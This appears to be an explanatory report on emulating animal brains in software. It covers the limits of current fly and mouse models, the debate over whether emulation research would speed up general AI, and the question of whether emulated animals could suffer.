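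This approach worked because biologists already knew that the circuit detects motion, and because the circuit repeats the same small pattern hundreds of times, so there were few values to find. For much of a mammal's brain, nobody could specify the task so precisely.

Both approaches face the problem that different sets of values can produce the same activity. Stimulating neurons would help rule out some of these sets, and MICrONS-sized samples are small enough for researchers to combine stimulation, recording and mapping in one animal.

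A rule derived from mice may also fail in people. Wildenberg and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in the cortex of rhesus macaques receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice. If human neurons are like those of macaques in this respect, each synapse may have a larger effect, and a rule based on mouse synapses would need correcting.

### Why learning rules are harder still

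The fast electrical behaviour of neurons is comparatively well understood. An experimenter can seal a glass electrode to a cell, inject a current, see the response within milliseconds and repeat the test many times on the same cell. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe this behaviour, date from 1952.

Learning is slower and much harder to observe. The best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse according to the order in which two neurons fire. Let Δt be the time from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one. In its simplest form, the change in the synapse's strength w is

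Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

The synapse strengthens if the sender fires first and weakens if it fires second. The effect fades when the spikes are more than some tens of milliseconds apart. The constants A and τ set its size and duration. But this rule fails to predict how the change depends on firing rate or on bursts of spikes. More elaborate versions track groups of spikes or the calcium entering the cell. None of these equations describes how synapses form and disappear over days.

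To learn the true rules, researchers would have to track many individual synapses for hours or days, along with the activity and chemistry that changed them. The best methods for imaging synapses destroy the tissue, so each brain provides only one snapshot. Comparing a trained mouse with an untrained one is of limited help because the two were probably wired differently before the training.

An error in the fast equations produces the wrong activity almost immediately, so builders can find and correct it. An error in a learning rule changes the connections gradually, so a model could pass every test for an hour and then slowly stop resembling the animal over the following week. Leaving learning out avoids this drift, but the emulation would then have at most the memories the animal had when it died.

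### What the large simulations contain

Existing mouse models avoid most of these problems by covering only a small region. In May 2026, the Allen Institute cited as an example of its progress a model of a column of the visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the mouse's total. A model of that size, which Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, has a core of about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by another 179,000 point neurons so that the core doesn't end abruptly. Filters that imitate the thalamus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, turn any film into spikes.

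The model's wiring follows statistical rules drawn from many experiments instead of a connectome. Billeh and colleagues adjusted the connections layer by layer until the neurons fired at realistic rates, then presented moving stripes to the model and compared its responses with recordings from mice. Agreement on firing rates is weak evidence for the model, because they had tuned it to match them. Its predictions about how the cortex is wired are more impressive, because independent experiments later confirmed some of them.

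A 2023 follow-up found that the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex's layers was wrong, even though the firing looked right. The researchers improved the pattern by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. This shows that different internal causes can produce similar activity.

The largest detailed model of rodent cortex, built by the Blue Brain Project, represents a rat's. It has 4.2 million neurons of 60 shapes, each divided into compartments. The software wired them by placing possible synapses wherever an axon passed close to another neuron's branches, then removing most of them until the density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method makes a brain only statistically realistic. The builders tested the model partly with data from other parts of the cortex, including regions that process whisker movements and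 vision.

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network without wiring data, using 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. One part of the network was shared across eight mice, and separate parts adapted it to each animal. The network predicted responses to films outside its training data, so it generalises within vision, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

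The number of neurons in a model is a poor guide to progress on its own. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. They estimated its connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each hundreds of times larger than a fly's entire brain. They then tuned the model to match changes in blood oxygen. Their work shows that a computer can simulate that many simple neurons, but nobody knows how the real neurons in any of those cubes are connected.

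### What it would take to run a mouse

Computing power is unlikely to limit mouse emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron and its synapses takes 0.3 million to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low end is for point neurons and the high end is for neurons with five compartments. For 70 million neurons, they estimate a total of around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ calculations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory.

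One graphics processor can calculate that fast, but the largest one considered holds only 288 gigabytes. The memory alone would require four to seven processors, which would have to exchange spikes constantly. The estimate does not include this traffic, although communication between chips often limits the speed of large simulations.

The figure also seems to depend on an efficient kind of software. A time-based simulation updates every neuron and synapse at each step, typically 10,000 times a second. Fifteen kilobytes hold about 3,750 numbers of the usual size, so even one calculation per number per step would require 37 million calculations a second for each neuron, about nine times the top of the range. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which could explain the lower figure. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and little existing brain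 simulation software is event-driven.

Both neuron models behind the estimate omit neuromodulation, long-term plasticity and non-neuronal cells, so a mouse emulation limited to the estimated computing power could not form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues also count only the computing needed to run a finished model. Fitting the model's parameters to data could take far more, and they found the amount too variable to estimate.

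## Estimating whether animal emulation speeds up AI

Mouse modellers lack the learning rules that AI developers would most like to borrow from a brain. So the first of the three risks, that emulation research speeds up AI, depends more on whether a model can learn than on how many neurons it has.

The people who debate this risk mostly have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Many of them fear that an AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so they want as much time as possible for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. On this view, anything that brings AGI closer does harm, even unintentionally.

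### The argument from partial emulations

The fullest statement of the danger is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which appeared in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation. An emulated person would start with human values, and might be able to raise their own intelligence and then protect everyone else from dangerous AI. The trouble comes earlier:

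1. An emulation has to copy many features of the brain, and some are much harder to get at than others, so researchers will master them at different times.
2. They will therefore be able to emulate powerful parts of a brain well before they can emulate a whole person.
3. AI developers are good at finding uses for such parts and will build them into their own systems.
4. Those systems will gain some of the brain's abilities without its human values.

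On this account, solving nearly the whole problem would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be bad. Most research programmes that make progress would end up in that range.

The argument comes down to an inequality. Let p be the chance that a programme produces a safe human emulation in time to help, B the benefit if it does, and C the harm that its partial results cause on the way. The programme is worth running only if

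pB > C.

The post's author thinks that p is small and that a programme causes C even when it fails. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities.

The author uses "partial brain emulation" broadly enough to include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, and even the tools for making one. Existing fly models easily qualify, yet none has noticeably advanced AI. The author answers that partial results without power are fairly early steps toward a human emulation. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because any harmless result can be dismissed as too early to matter.

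The author also considers ways to avoid the dangerous middle stage. A secret project could withhold its partial results, but the author doubts that such a long, complicated effort would stay secret. Researchers might copy a brain without studying how it works, but a team that could copy a whole human brain could have copied a piece of cortex some time before. They might also leave out learning, as most current models do. The emulation would then behave like the person for perhaps 30 seconds but not for ten minutes. The author thinks such a short-lived copy would be about as useful as a modern language model, which developers already have.

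Machine learning offers another shortcut, and the author thinks it makes matters worse. If builders don't know how some part of the brain works, they can train an artificial component until the whole model performs well. But finding a component that works is much easier than finding the one the brain uses. The resulting model could resemble a person over half a minute and then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. Builders would also show AI companies how to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable machine.

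Fly research gives some support to this point. The controller that Jin and colleagues trained on the fly's wiring walks well, even though it probably treats many inhibitory neurons as excitatory. But the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues is a counterexample. Training it for a task also recovered properties of the living circuit, probably because the real wiring left few other solutions. So filling gaps by training reduces fidelity more when builders know less of the wiring.

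Some people in the field would welcome the transfer. Schons describes emulation models as a tool for studying the computational solutions found in nature, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

The post's author is not a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as mostly recent. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. The warning is about projects that aim at a working human emulation, so it applies to emulating an animal only to the extent that this is a step towards emulating a human.

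### Coupled technologies

The worry predates the current animal models. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "technology coupling". Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other, either because the other is a necessary step towards it or an obvious application of it. If emulation is coupled to brain-inspired AI, speeding up emulation would also speed up brain-inspired AI.

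In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon had already explained how work on emulation could speed up AI. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of how neurons process information, and all three also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more research funding could ease it, but left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. A workshop report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, is often cited for the resulting view that emulation before AGI would be desirable but is unrealistic.

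Salamon's case for wanting emulation first depended partly on speed. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 years to work on safety. A more recent LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), estimates that early human emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed, because thousands of processors would have to exchange signals at every step. Four years would then become 20, which is still useful but makes B smaller and pB > C harder to satisfy.

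How closely emulation and AI are linked depends on whether people can emulate a brain without understanding it, which was the hope in the 2008 roadmap. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop where Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, raised the possibility that emulation research would reveal how to build superintelligent AI. Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that it need not. Emulation requires researchers to reproduce what neurons do at a low level, which might tell them little about the algorithms those neurons carry out.

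Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, disagrees. His *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) compares two kinds of emulation. One is an unreadable file that behaves like a particular person and breaks if anyone alters it. Byrnes would like that kind, because nobody could use it for anything else, but he doesn't think it is achievable. The other is a readable program, with learning algorithms its builders understand and a large set of values scanned from one person's brain. Anyone with that program could enlarge the cortex tenfold, or replace the person's innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. Byrnes expects that if the underlying research became public, other brain-like AI would follow human emulations within a couple of years at most.

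His evidence is how long it takes to reproduce even simple behaviour from the bottom up. When a mother rat suckles her young, certain neurons in her hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes. Researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but they still needed decades to build a model that produced the pulses. The cells coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Researchers who didn't know what the cells were for would have struggled to tell that their model was missing something.

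The simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues suggests that recordings can partly replace understanding when building an emulation. The team corrected the fly's smell circuit by matching its activity to that of real flies, which required measurements but no theory of smell. Good recordings could therefore weaken the coupling between emulation and AI progress in small animals. The coupling should be stronger in mice, because nobody can record most of a mouse's brain and builders will have to rely more on understanding.

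### What a connectome reveals about learning and motives

Byrnes nevertheless wants more connectomes, and argued for them in 2023. His argument rests on dividing the brain into two kinds of machinery. The cortex, the cerebellum and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deeper, contain many specialised circuits for innate drives such as hunger. Byrnes believes that in humans these drives are also the root of compassion.

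The distinction is easier to see in symbols. Let W(t) be the strengths of the connections in the learning regions, x(t) the activity of the neurons, and r(t) a signal that marks events as good or bad for the animal. Learning then follows some rule L:

W(t+1) = L(W(t), x(t), r(t)).

The hypothalamus and brainstem produce the signal r from the brain's activity and the state of the body, b(t):

r(t) = R(x(t), b(t)).

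A connectome shows W at the moment of death, which reflects what the animal had learned. It does not show L, because many different learning rules could have led to the same connections. A map of the regions that compute R shows much of the mechanism, because evolution, rather than experience, laid down most of that wiring.

If this is right, connectomes help alignment researchers more than AI developers. Developers already have language models that are very good at applying existing knowledge, and a mouse's memories would add little. They would gain much more from L, the ability to work out something new. Alignment researchers could use R to find out what makes people care about one another, and perhaps to build similar motives into an AI. Byrnes wants them to understand R well before anyone understands L, but most neuroscientists interested in algorithms currently study the learning regions.

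A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently Byrnes, says that the brain regions that control motives contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that scientists carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate the job would take centuries, so the commenter wants connectomics to speed it up. But they think another map of the cortex would reveal little, because tens of thousands of papers and the MICrONS data already describe it.

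Recent work on another fish complicates this argument. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University mapped part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, where a circuit resembling the cerebellum learns to predict sensations. By combining the map with other information, the team produced what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. So a connectome can help researchers find L, at least in a small circuit where other evidence narrows the possibilities. Byrnes counts the cerebellum itself as a learning system. It is therefore too strong to say that a connectome shows only what an animal knows, though this result does not show that the same approach would work in the cortex.

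A further problem is that Byrnes wants the hypothalamus and brainstem mapped before the cortex, and researchers are not mapping mammalian brains in that order. A complete mouse connectome would include the hypothalamus and brainstem, but MICrONS, which combined a wiring map with recordings of neural activity, covered only visual cortex. So this combination, which is the most useful for finding learning rules, is arriving first for the cortex.

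The post's author accepts only "a little bit" that connectomics might be an exception to the general warning. They think publishing a whole connectome would probably make a dangerous partial emulation significantly easier to build, and doubt it would do much for alignment. Byrnes's apparent reply concedes that even an ideal connectomics project might bring AGI slightly closer, but judges the knowledge worth that risk. It also agrees that an organisation aiming for a true human emulation would probably do harm. The two sides disagree about connectome maps, and about how much time before AGI is worth giving up to learn about human motives.

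### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

One company, Flourish, is already looking for L. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing *Wired*, says that Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth coming from Bezos. Its founders, who started the company in 2025, are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create Internet Explorer and sold a neural interface company to Meta.

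Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. The laboratory will focus partly on cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many neuroscientists consider important processing units. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that the founders want to find the brain's "core algorithm" by mapping real neurons and their connections. The company hopes for a breakthrough within five years. SiliconANGLE reports that it wants to offer a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices before then.

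Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), which reported on the funding talks in April, described Flourish's goal as energy-efficient AI. Flourish says a server-grade graphics processor uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts. The company is aiming for 20 to 50 watts, which is 12 to 30 times less than one such processor uses. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish plans to do this with new AI architectures rather than new chips.

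Lower power use would let companies run more copies of an AI system on the same amount of electricity, but each copy would be no more capable. A model that kept learning after its release, as an animal does, could have abilities its developers had not trained into it. Continuous learning is much closer to what the post's author fears.

Flourish has raised half a billion dollars to look for something useful in the brain, which supports the claim that AI developers would use partial emulations if they had them. But it is not yet evidence of danger. According to Tech Times, the company has not shown a working system, and nobody knows whether a single core algorithm exists. Flourish also doesn't need to emulate an animal, because if it learned how a cortical column works, it could discard the rest of the brain.

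That last point can weaken the case against emulation research as well as support it. If companies are going to study the cortex anyway, a public mouse project adds less to the risk. The post's author accepts that an emulation project would have little left to reveal if Flourish or another group had already found the dangerous algorithms. But until then, the author thinks a talented emulation team could supply the piece a company lacks.

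### Would $100 million bring AGI a day closer?

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped substantially with the estimate.

The calculation has two inputs. Let F be the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and S the amount that the world spends each year on neuroscience relevant to AI. If $100 million of emulation research contributes as much as any other $100 million of that spending, it brings AGI forward by

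365 × F × ($100 million / S) days.

The estimate does not depend on how long AGI takes, because two effects cancel. If AGI takes longer, neuroscience has more AI progress to contribute to, but $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done in the meantime.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
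| AGI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo labels the last row "per year of AI timeline", which seems to be a mistake, because the figures are totals if the length of the wait cancels out. If the label were correct, the central estimate would be about eight days for a ten-year wait.

Spending is the less troublesome input, although the memo contains three figures for it. The calculation uses $1–2 billion a year. Elsewhere the memo gives $2–4 billion for neuroscience relevant to computation, and $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience, from the State of Brain Emulation Report. With F at 3%, spending of $0.5 billion gives 2.2 days and $4 billion gives about six and a half hours. Even if neuroscience supplied 10% of AI progress and yearly spending were only $0.5 billion, the answer would be about a week.

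F is harder to justify. The author sorts 20 major ideas in AI by how much neuroscience influenced them. It strongly influenced two, the original concept of a neural network and convolutional networks, which process images. It weakly influenced five and had no influence on the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. From this, the author estimates neuroscience's contribution at up to 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. A comparison with research budgets gives a similarly low figure, since AI companies spend $100–200 billion a year on research and development.

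This history is a weak guide to what a brain emulation would contribute, because nobody has had one to learn from. The post similarly attributes the lack of transfer so far to neuroscience being hard and not having progressed very far. If the useful knowledge comes only near the end of that progress, a count of past ideas will miss it.

The memo makes some allowance for this. Suppose neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of supplying an insight that AI needs, and that the insight saves five years. The expected saving is one year per decade, which gives the 10% in the "high" column. But the calculation still treats emulation research as average neuroscience. A project to build a learning model of the cortex should be more likely than average to find such an insight, and a project to map a fly's nerve cord less likely.

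The estimate of 0.8 days saved on average is equivalent to about a 1 in 2,400 chance of saving five years. Even that chance seems too high for $100 million spent on fly connectomes, but it may be too low for a programme to build a mouse cortex that learns. If such a programme had a 1% chance of saving AI developers five years, the expected saving would be 18 days.

So the one-day figure is a reasonable estimate for emulation research as a whole at its present size. It doesn't refute the partial-emulation argument, which is about what would happen if a project came close to succeeding. It also covers only $100 million of spending. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, the central estimate would then be about eight days.

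### What a fly, a fish and a mouse could offer AI

A fly emulation could give engineers compact circuits for steering, steadying a body and learning about smells. The best evidence of practical value is the controller Jin and colleagues trained, but the advantage of real fly wiring may not generalize, and AI developers have other ways to train controllers. Flies also have no cortex. A fly emulation would probably lead to better small robots, which are a long way from AGI.

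Emulating the worm would help AI even less, and mostly indirectly, through methods for inferring what a neuron does from its structure. Researchers could later apply these methods to mammals. The post's definition of a partial emulation includes such methods, but they become dangerous only when someone has mammalian data to use them on.

Byrnes's distinction starts to matter with the larval zebrafish. A fish has a hypothalamus and a brainstem, so its connectome could show how a whole vertebrate brain sets its motives. It has no layered neocortex like a mammal's, so the connectome would reveal less about the learning system that most interests AI companies. The fish therefore has the best ratio of possible alignment benefit to AI risk of any of the animals, though both may be small. Byrnes worries that the drives behind human social behaviour differ even from those of chimpanzees, and a week-old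 fish is much less like a human than a chimpanzee is. Fish brains can also reveal something about learning, as the elephantnose fish shows.

The disagreement becomes serious with the mouse, because it has a cortex. Byrnes thinks the mammalian cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. If so, researchers who understood one patch of it would understand much of the rest, and perhaps of the human cortex too. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a reader argued that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The post's author replied that the danger was that someone else could take the mouse cortex, multiply its size and train it while the emulation team was still working towards a human.

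Computing power would probably not prevent a company from scaling a mouse emulation up to a human's number of neurons. If a mouse brain fits on four to seven large processors, a mouse-like brain of that size would need roughly 5,000 to 8,000. The LessWrong memo suggests that adding long-term learning doubles the memory each synapse needs, which raises the total to between 10,000 and 17,000. A large AI company could afford that. However, this estimate excludes the extra wiring that a bigger brain would need, and fitting the model could cost much more than running it.

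No one knows whether the enlarged cortex would be any smarter. Human brains may differ from mouse brains in more than size, and a cortex that evolved to run a mouse might not make use of a thousand times more neurons. The same reader pointed out that researchers can already see every activation inside a language model and still don't know how it thinks. A complete record of a mouse's neurons might be just as hard to understand. This is a good objection to the idea that an emulation would reveal the brain's algorithm, but a weaker one to the worry that developers would train the copied cortex without understanding it, as they already do with language models.

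Much depends on what kind of mouse emulation someone builds. Three things that a headline might call "a mouse brain on a computer" carry very different risks:

| Mouse project | What it would contain | Likely value to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Connections at the moment of death | Low, unless other data reveal how they formed |
| Emulation with fixed connections | Fast activity and existing memories | Low to moderate, because it cannot learn |
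| Emulation that learns as a mouse does | A working version of the cortex's learning rule | Possibly high |

The minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define does not require plasticity, so a team could reach the mouse milestone without working out how cortex learns, which is what most worries the post's author. A company could also work out how a small piece of cortex learns without emulating a mouse. The warning sign is therefore a cortical model that learns a new task by biological rules, performs well on tasks nobody tuned it for, and improves as it gets larger. No model described so far does all three.

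### If AI keeps advancing without the brain

However, AI is already improving quickly with almost no help from neuroscience. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before a human emulation. If that is right, an insight from emulating a mouse brain in the late 2030s would come too late to speed up AGI. Earlier insights would also help less, since a discovery can't bring AGI forward by five years if it is only two years away.

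Emulations would also compete poorly with human workers and other AI. The memo estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than hiring a person, and predicts that purpose-built AI would do almost any mental work better and more cheaply. A company would therefore have little reason to run a copied brain as it is. It would want the brain's learning rule, but only if that rule did something the company's existing methods could not.

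The post answers with a dilemma for people who support emulation as a way to make AI safe. They must believe that a human emulation could do something important that AI cannot, or there would be no point in building one. But then the research would put this ability into a computer, where AI companies could take it. The reasoning is sound for this group, but it has less force against people who want emulations for medicine or basic science. Conversely, if AI already matches the brain in everything that matters, partial emulations would give AI companies no dangerous new abilities.

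The risk is therefore greatest if AI stops advancing by its present methods, either because those methods reach a limit or because governments ban further development. Companies that had reached a limit would have a strong reason to study the brain for a new approach. Under a ban, research on new learning algorithms could continue in emulation laboratories under another name, and the post's author fears that this would gradually weaken the ban. Both situations would also make a finished human emulation more valuable, so people who agree on these facts still disagree about whether to fund the work.

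## Estimating the risk of suffering in emulated animals

A mouse emulation that learned like a mouse would be valuable to AI developers, but it would also be harder to dismiss as a mere program, because it might reproduce enough of the animal to be able to suffer. This risk depends on whether the emulation is sentient, meaning able to feel pain, pleasure or emotions, and nobody knows how to measure sentience in software.

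### Sandberg's rule

In 2014, Sandberg proposed a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, which judges the treatment of an emulation by comparing it with the treatment of the real animal. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, researchers should assume that an emulation might have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. They would owe an emulated mouse the same consideration as a real one, even without knowing whether the emulation feels anything.

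The main reason is uncertainty about whether software can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicts that people will disagree about this and will have no easy way to prove it. Wrongly assuming that an emulated mouse doesn't feel pain is also the worse mistake, because researchers may torment it without noticing, whereas the opposite mistake loses them some time and some experiments. The fact that nobody has yet come across suffering software isn't reassuring either. Sandberg points out in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that people have only ever been flesh and blood, so they have had no chance to experience it.

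Sandberg also gives a reason for restraint that concerns the experimenter and would hold even if the emulation felt nothing. Someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a living mouse's tail. But this reason also applies to cruelty in video games, so it can't show that anyone owes the emulation anything.

The rule places few restrictions on people who emulate worms or flies, because laboratories place few on what researchers do to invertebrates, but it places many more on people who emulate a mouse.

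### Precautions in a virtual laboratory

Animal researchers already follow three principles that William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes them as replacement (using methods that avoid animals), reduction (using fewer animals to learn the same amount), and refinement (causing each animal less distress).

Most of Sandberg's precautions are refinements. An experimenter could give an emulated mouse virtual painkillers, which might work far better than real ones because the software could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Builders could also omit the pain systems from the start. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also wants virtual animals to have a good quality of life. That might mean improving a virtual world that is too boring, and deciding when to end the life of an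 emulation in distress.

To remove pain from an emulation, its builders can disconnect the sensory neurons that detect injury. But fear, hunger and exhaustion arise deeper in the brain, and a team that copied the brain without understanding it might not know what to disconnect to remove those. Removing pain would also make the emulation less faithful and of little use for testing painkillers.

There is also an ethical objection. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* considers living laboratory animals genetically altered to feel less pain. It argues that the animals' flourishing and deaths would still matter, as would interfering with their abilities and using them as mere instruments. If this is true of a living mouse, Sandberg's rule implies that it is also true of an emulated one.

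### Whether the rule is too cautious for crude models

Taken literally, the rule could protect almost any program that someone calls a brain. Sandberg once wondered whether switching off an office computer had killed the small neural network running on it, and decided it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria people crush when they walk across a floor. In the mid-2010s, he told Ars Technica that no existing simulation worried him, but that he expected this to change in a few years.

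The rule applies only "absent countervailing evidence", which allows an exception for crude models. The simplest such evidence would be electrical activity in the model that looked nothing like the real animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model was probably not conscious, but Sandberg finds that case more worrying because it is closer to a real brain.

The fly that Minnick and colleagues simulated shows how this exception would work. At first, most of its smell cells fired regardless of the odour, unlike a living fly's, which is good countervailing evidence. The team then corrected the fault and so removed one reason for dismissing the model. As builders make a model more accurate, they have fewer grounds for ignoring its welfare, but the rule doesn't specify how closely the model must match the animal.

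In the LessWrong discussion *Ethics of brain emulation*, a commenter objected that a draft of Sandberg's paper discussed the suffering of software without defining suffering. Another replied that Sandberg admits in the draft that nobody yet has a good understanding of what suffering is, and that science has no fully objective definition of pain either. The reply is fair, but without a definition researchers can't say which feature of a model would make the rule apply, and they need a theory of consciousness to identify it.

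### Theories of what could feel

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and, together with the animal's other states, leads to avoidance. Software could therefore feel pain if it had a state that played the same role.

Functionalists disagree about how closely a system's internal workings must match a brain's for it to have the same kind of mind. If only inputs and outputs matter, a simulation that always behaved like a mouse would have a mouse's mind. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion defends a similar view, that morality should depend on an algorithm's output rather than its contents. Another answers that a paralysed person produces no visible output and still suffers. The first replies that what counts is what the person's brain would do in other circumstances.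 Most functionalists also require the right internal organisation, which an emulation would copy but a simulation might not.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation would have to copy processes inside each cell to be conscious, and a network of point neurons would feel nothing, however closely it reproduced the animal's behaviour.

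Under other theories, the program a computer runs does not affect whether it is conscious. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts constrain one another's past and future states. Consciousness therefore depends on the causal structure of the chip, which is much the same whether the chip runs an emulated mouse brain or a spreadsheet. Supporters of the theory conclude that an emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no experience, though they allow that hardware wired like a brain might be different.

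According to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living biological systems rather than to computation. If he is right, no emulation on a computer would feel anything, even with a simulated body.

| What consciousness requires | Today's virtual flies | A detailed mouse emulation on ordinary chips |
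|---|---|---|
| The right behaviour in every situation | No | Yes, if it always behaves like a mouse |
| The right internal organisation | Very doubtful | Yes, if the copy is detailed enough |
| Chemical and electrical processes inside neurons | No | Only if the copy includes them |
| The right physical structure in the hardware | No, or almost none | No, or almost none |
| A living system | No | No |

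Behavioural tests alone cannot determine whether an emulation is conscious. Two identical emulations running on different hardware could pass all the same tests, yet only one might be conscious according to integrated information theory.

### Birch's precautionary approach

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doesn't try to choose between the theories. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, he said he would give no single theory more than a 50% chance of being correct. The interview covers emulated worms and flies alongside other uncertain cases, such as people with severe brain injuries.

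Overconfidence about whether those patients can feel pain can lead to harm. In 1994, an expert task force declared that people in a vegetative state could not feel pain, because the necessary parts of the cortex were inactive. Doctors thought that one patient, Kate Bainbridge, was in such a state and gave her no pain relief. She later recovered and described what she had felt. Specialists who reviewed such diagnoses estimated that about 40% were wrong.

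The comparison with emulations is limited because Bainbridge had a living human brain, which everyone already knew was the kind of thing that could feel, while nobody knows whether any computer can. Her case is a good argument against confidently denying sentience, but it doesn't make sentience in software more likely.

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes replacing the question of whether a system is sentient with the more practical question of whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. An investigation priority falls short of that standard but deserves further research. Precautions should then be proportionate to the risk, because "err on the side of caution" could mean anything from a tiny gesture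 to a complete change in how people live.

Birch also requires some positive evidence. He imagines someone who warns people never to use antibacterial soap on Tuesdays because it hurts the bacteria. Nobody can prove that bacteria feel nothing, but there is no evidence for the warning. The case for caution is stronger for a fly-shaped program with a few reflexes, though perhaps only slightly.

For an emulation, the evidence has to support three separate claims. Let a be the probability that the original animal is sentient. Let c be the probability that software on ordinary computers can be sentient at all, and m the probability that this particular model copies whatever matters. If each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the probability that the emulation is sentient is

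P = a × c × m.

Animal research bears mainly on a. The disputes between theories affect c most, and the tests that builders run on their models affect m.

### Which animals are likely to feel

For the worm, the evidence is awkward. *The conscious nematode*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a list of pain markers from a British review of sentience in crabs, octopuses and their relatives. It finds ample support for four of the markers in nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*:

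- sensory neurons that detect injury
- brain regions that combine information
- responses to painkillers
- sophisticated learning by association

Under the review's method, strong evidence for three markers is enough to count as "substantial evidence" of sentience.

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues instead that if an animal people presume to be unconscious has these markers, some of the markers must be poor. Both conclusions fit the facts, so which one someone accepts depends mostly on how likely they already thought worm sentience was. The markers would be even weaker evidence of sentience in an emulated worm, because a programmer could easily make it respond to simulated painkillers.

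The case for sentience is stronger for insects. Some theories locate the basis of simple experience in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. Insects have no midbrain like a vertebrate's, but Birch says that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the bee's brain, seems to have evolved to do a very similar job. Flies also have a central complex.

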